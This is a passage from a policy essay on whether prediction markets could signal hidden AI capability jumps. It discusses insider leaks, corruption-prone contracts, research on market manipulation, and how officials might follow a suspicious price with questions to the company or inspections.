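A lawyer who commented on the Manifold case argued that leaks do longer-term harm because people whose secrets leak will share them with fewer people next time. If each insider has a 1% chance of betting, cutting the number of insiders from 30 to five lowers the chance of any bet from 26% to 5%. One successful market could therefore make the next jump much harder to detect. The added secrecy could also make the model less safe if the 25 people who lost access included those who would have noticed a problem.

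Companies can't keep shrinking the group of people who know about a model, though. A model that only five people may use can't write much of the company's code, and OpenAI needed more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4. Secrecy is easiest in the first weeks, before many staff need the model, which is also when an early warning would be most useful.

### Bets that reward changing the outcome

Some traders can bring about the event they bet on. Macey and Enriques call a contract "corruption-prone" if its traders, or people under their influence, can materially affect whether it pays. Former congressman George Santos bet on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, and tried to move the price by posting misleading hints about his plans. The CFTC made him give up about $17,600, fined him $17,500 and banned him from trading for three years.

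Macey and Enriques compare corruption-prone contracts to life insurance on a stranger. Courts refuse to enforce those policies, even when no murder has occurred, because the holder would profit from the stranger's death. Macey and Enriques want exchanges to likewise refuse to list corruption-prone contracts unless safeguards remove the danger or the stakes are trivial.

Many AI contracts would fall into this category. A manager who had bet on a release by 31 March could skip a week of safety tests to meet the date, and a tester who had bet against it could find reasons for delay. A contract on a serious AI incident would be worse. If contracts cost 5 cents each, an engineer could buy $5,000 worth, switch off a safeguard, and collect $100,000 if an incident followed. Macey and Enriques give similar warnings about bets on website outages and power cuts.

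Contracts that settle on a published number also give traders a reason to manipulate that number. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) concludes that when traders manipulate the market that settles a contract, they take money from other traders and make that market's prices less informative. A trader with a large bet on an AI leaderboard might likewise try to flood it with votes just before the deadline.

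Barring a company's staff from betting on it, the obvious safeguard, would exclude the people whose knowledge the market is meant to collect. A bet on what was true on a past date, as suggested earlier, works better because nobody can profit by changing that fact. Macey and Enriques similarly distinguish knowing an outcome from controlling it. Insiders could still gain by leaking or hiding the evidence that settles the bet.

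The US government faced this problem in 2003, when it planned the Policy Analysis Market, a market on political events in the Middle East. Critics said that terrorists could profit from their own attacks or place misleading bets to distract the authorities, and the government cancelled the project within days of the press coverage. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) say in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that the market would not have allowed bets on where or when terrorists would strike. Macey and Enriques think some of the planned contracts were dangerous and others, such as those on regime change, were not.

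### False signals

A company that wants to look further ahead than it is could buy contracts on its own breakthrough. Macey and Enriques think such manipulation usually defeats itself, because the manipulator buys at prices they believe are wrong and loses money when the contracts settle. That gives speculators good reason not to try it, but a company may want something other than trading profits. In the subsidised market described earlier, moving the price from 5% to 50% costs about $6,400. A company raising $1 billion from investors would gain $10 million if the resulting excitement got it a 1% better price.

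Hanson and Oprea's *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) gives a reason to worry less about manipulation. It adds a manipulator to Kyle's model of insider trading. This trader has a target price and suffers a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the market price and the target. Other traders know only roughly what the target is.

Other traders can allow for the manipulation they expect, so the manipulator's average target price has no effect on the market price. The part they can't predict acts like noise trading. This makes it more profitable to become informed, so the price can end up more accurate on average than without the manipulator. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson predicts that a real-money market open to almost anyone will become more accurate as more wealthy interests are known to want to manipulate it.

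Early laboratory tests of market manipulation were encouraging. In one, some traders earned a bonus for raising the price, but the others knew which way they would push it and allowed for that. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues paid some traders to mislead observers who were forecasting an asset's value from its price. The traders tried, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

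*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) gave the manipulator more power. Eight ordinary traders each received a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. The manipulator knew the truth, held a third of all the money and was paid only according to how much forecasters staked on the wrong answer. The correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69 and 0.59 in two sessions without manipulators, and 0.02 in the session with them. Each version ran only once, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The most successful forecasters in the session with manipulators ignored the price and looked at the balance of unfilled offers to buy and sell, which the manipulators had distorted less.

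Manipulation can also last in real markets. In 817 markets on Manifold, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices were easier to shift in markets with few traders and no matching question on another site. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest the changes lasted because they were small enough to look plausible. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) adds that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets that capped each trader at a few thousand dollars, which also limited what a rich manipulator could do.

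A contract on a secret AI model doesn't meet several of the conditions for Hanson and Oprea's result. Outsiders can't buy a company's test scores, and insiders would be only slightly more willing to trade if extra noise helped hide their trades. If that noise doubled a lone insider's expected profit from $1,000 to $2,000, as in the earlier example, an engineer with $3 million to lose would accept at most a 0.07% chance of being caught, up from 0.03%.

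That leaves sceptics to correct a false price. They would have to stake about $23,000 to win $6,400 by pushing it back from 50% to 5% in the subsidised market, against an opponent who might know something they don't. The company could repeat its push ten times for $64,000. A company with a real jump to hide could push the price down the same way.

### From a price to knowledge

Suppose a bank could spend $1 million on urgent security work that would save it $10 million if a hidden model was good at hacking. The work is worth doing if the chance of such a model is above 10%. If a flag puts the chance of a hidden jump at 19%, but only a quarter of jumps involve hacking, the chance of a hidden model that is good at hacking is under 5%, and the bank should wait. The price doesn't show which kind of jump it is, so somebody has to find out.

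Anyone can start by looking through the trader's past bets and the unfilled offers. This takes a few hours and may show that the trader is an ordinary gambler, as Abrams seems to have found with the Senate bets. But as Macey and Enriques point out, a public ledger shows neither who owns a wallet nor where its owner got the information.

The next step is to ask the company a specific question. Asking whether any employee has, since 1 June, used a model that scores above 60% on a named test is harder to evade than asking "Do you have a much stronger model?" Even so, a company can decline to answer. Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it had first set its model to work on the problem, and waited some time for an answer. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his team's work in Codex. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no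 answer.

A refusal is still weak evidence. Suppose a company with a hidden jump would refuse to answer 80% of the time and deny it 10% of the time, while a company without one would refuse 40% of the time and deny it 60% of the time. If the chance of a jump was 19% before asking, a refusal raises it to 32% and a denial lowers it to 4%. Companies can weaken this evidence by refusing every such question, whether or not they have anything to hide. A legal duty to answer truthfully would make the question much more useful.

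An inspection could settle the matter. Inspectors would need the company's list of recent training runs, its records of which models staff use, and access to its strongest model. They could then give that model and the best public one the same tests under the same conditions. The difference in scores would show how large the jump was and in which skills. Borderline cases like Model 2 would still require judgement, and a company might keep a model out of its records.

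A suspicious price could give US officials a reason to use the powers in the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. At 19%, though, about four in five inspections would find nothing, and a company could trigger an inspection of a competitor by spending $6,400. Officials could limit this by inspecting every large developer on a regular schedule and using prices only to decide whom to visit first.

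Inspectors could also limit what they made public. They might warn banks about a hacking ability within days and tell everyone else only that a stronger model existed, leaving out how the company had built it. Rivals would still learn that such a model was possible, but the people most at risk would know what to protect.
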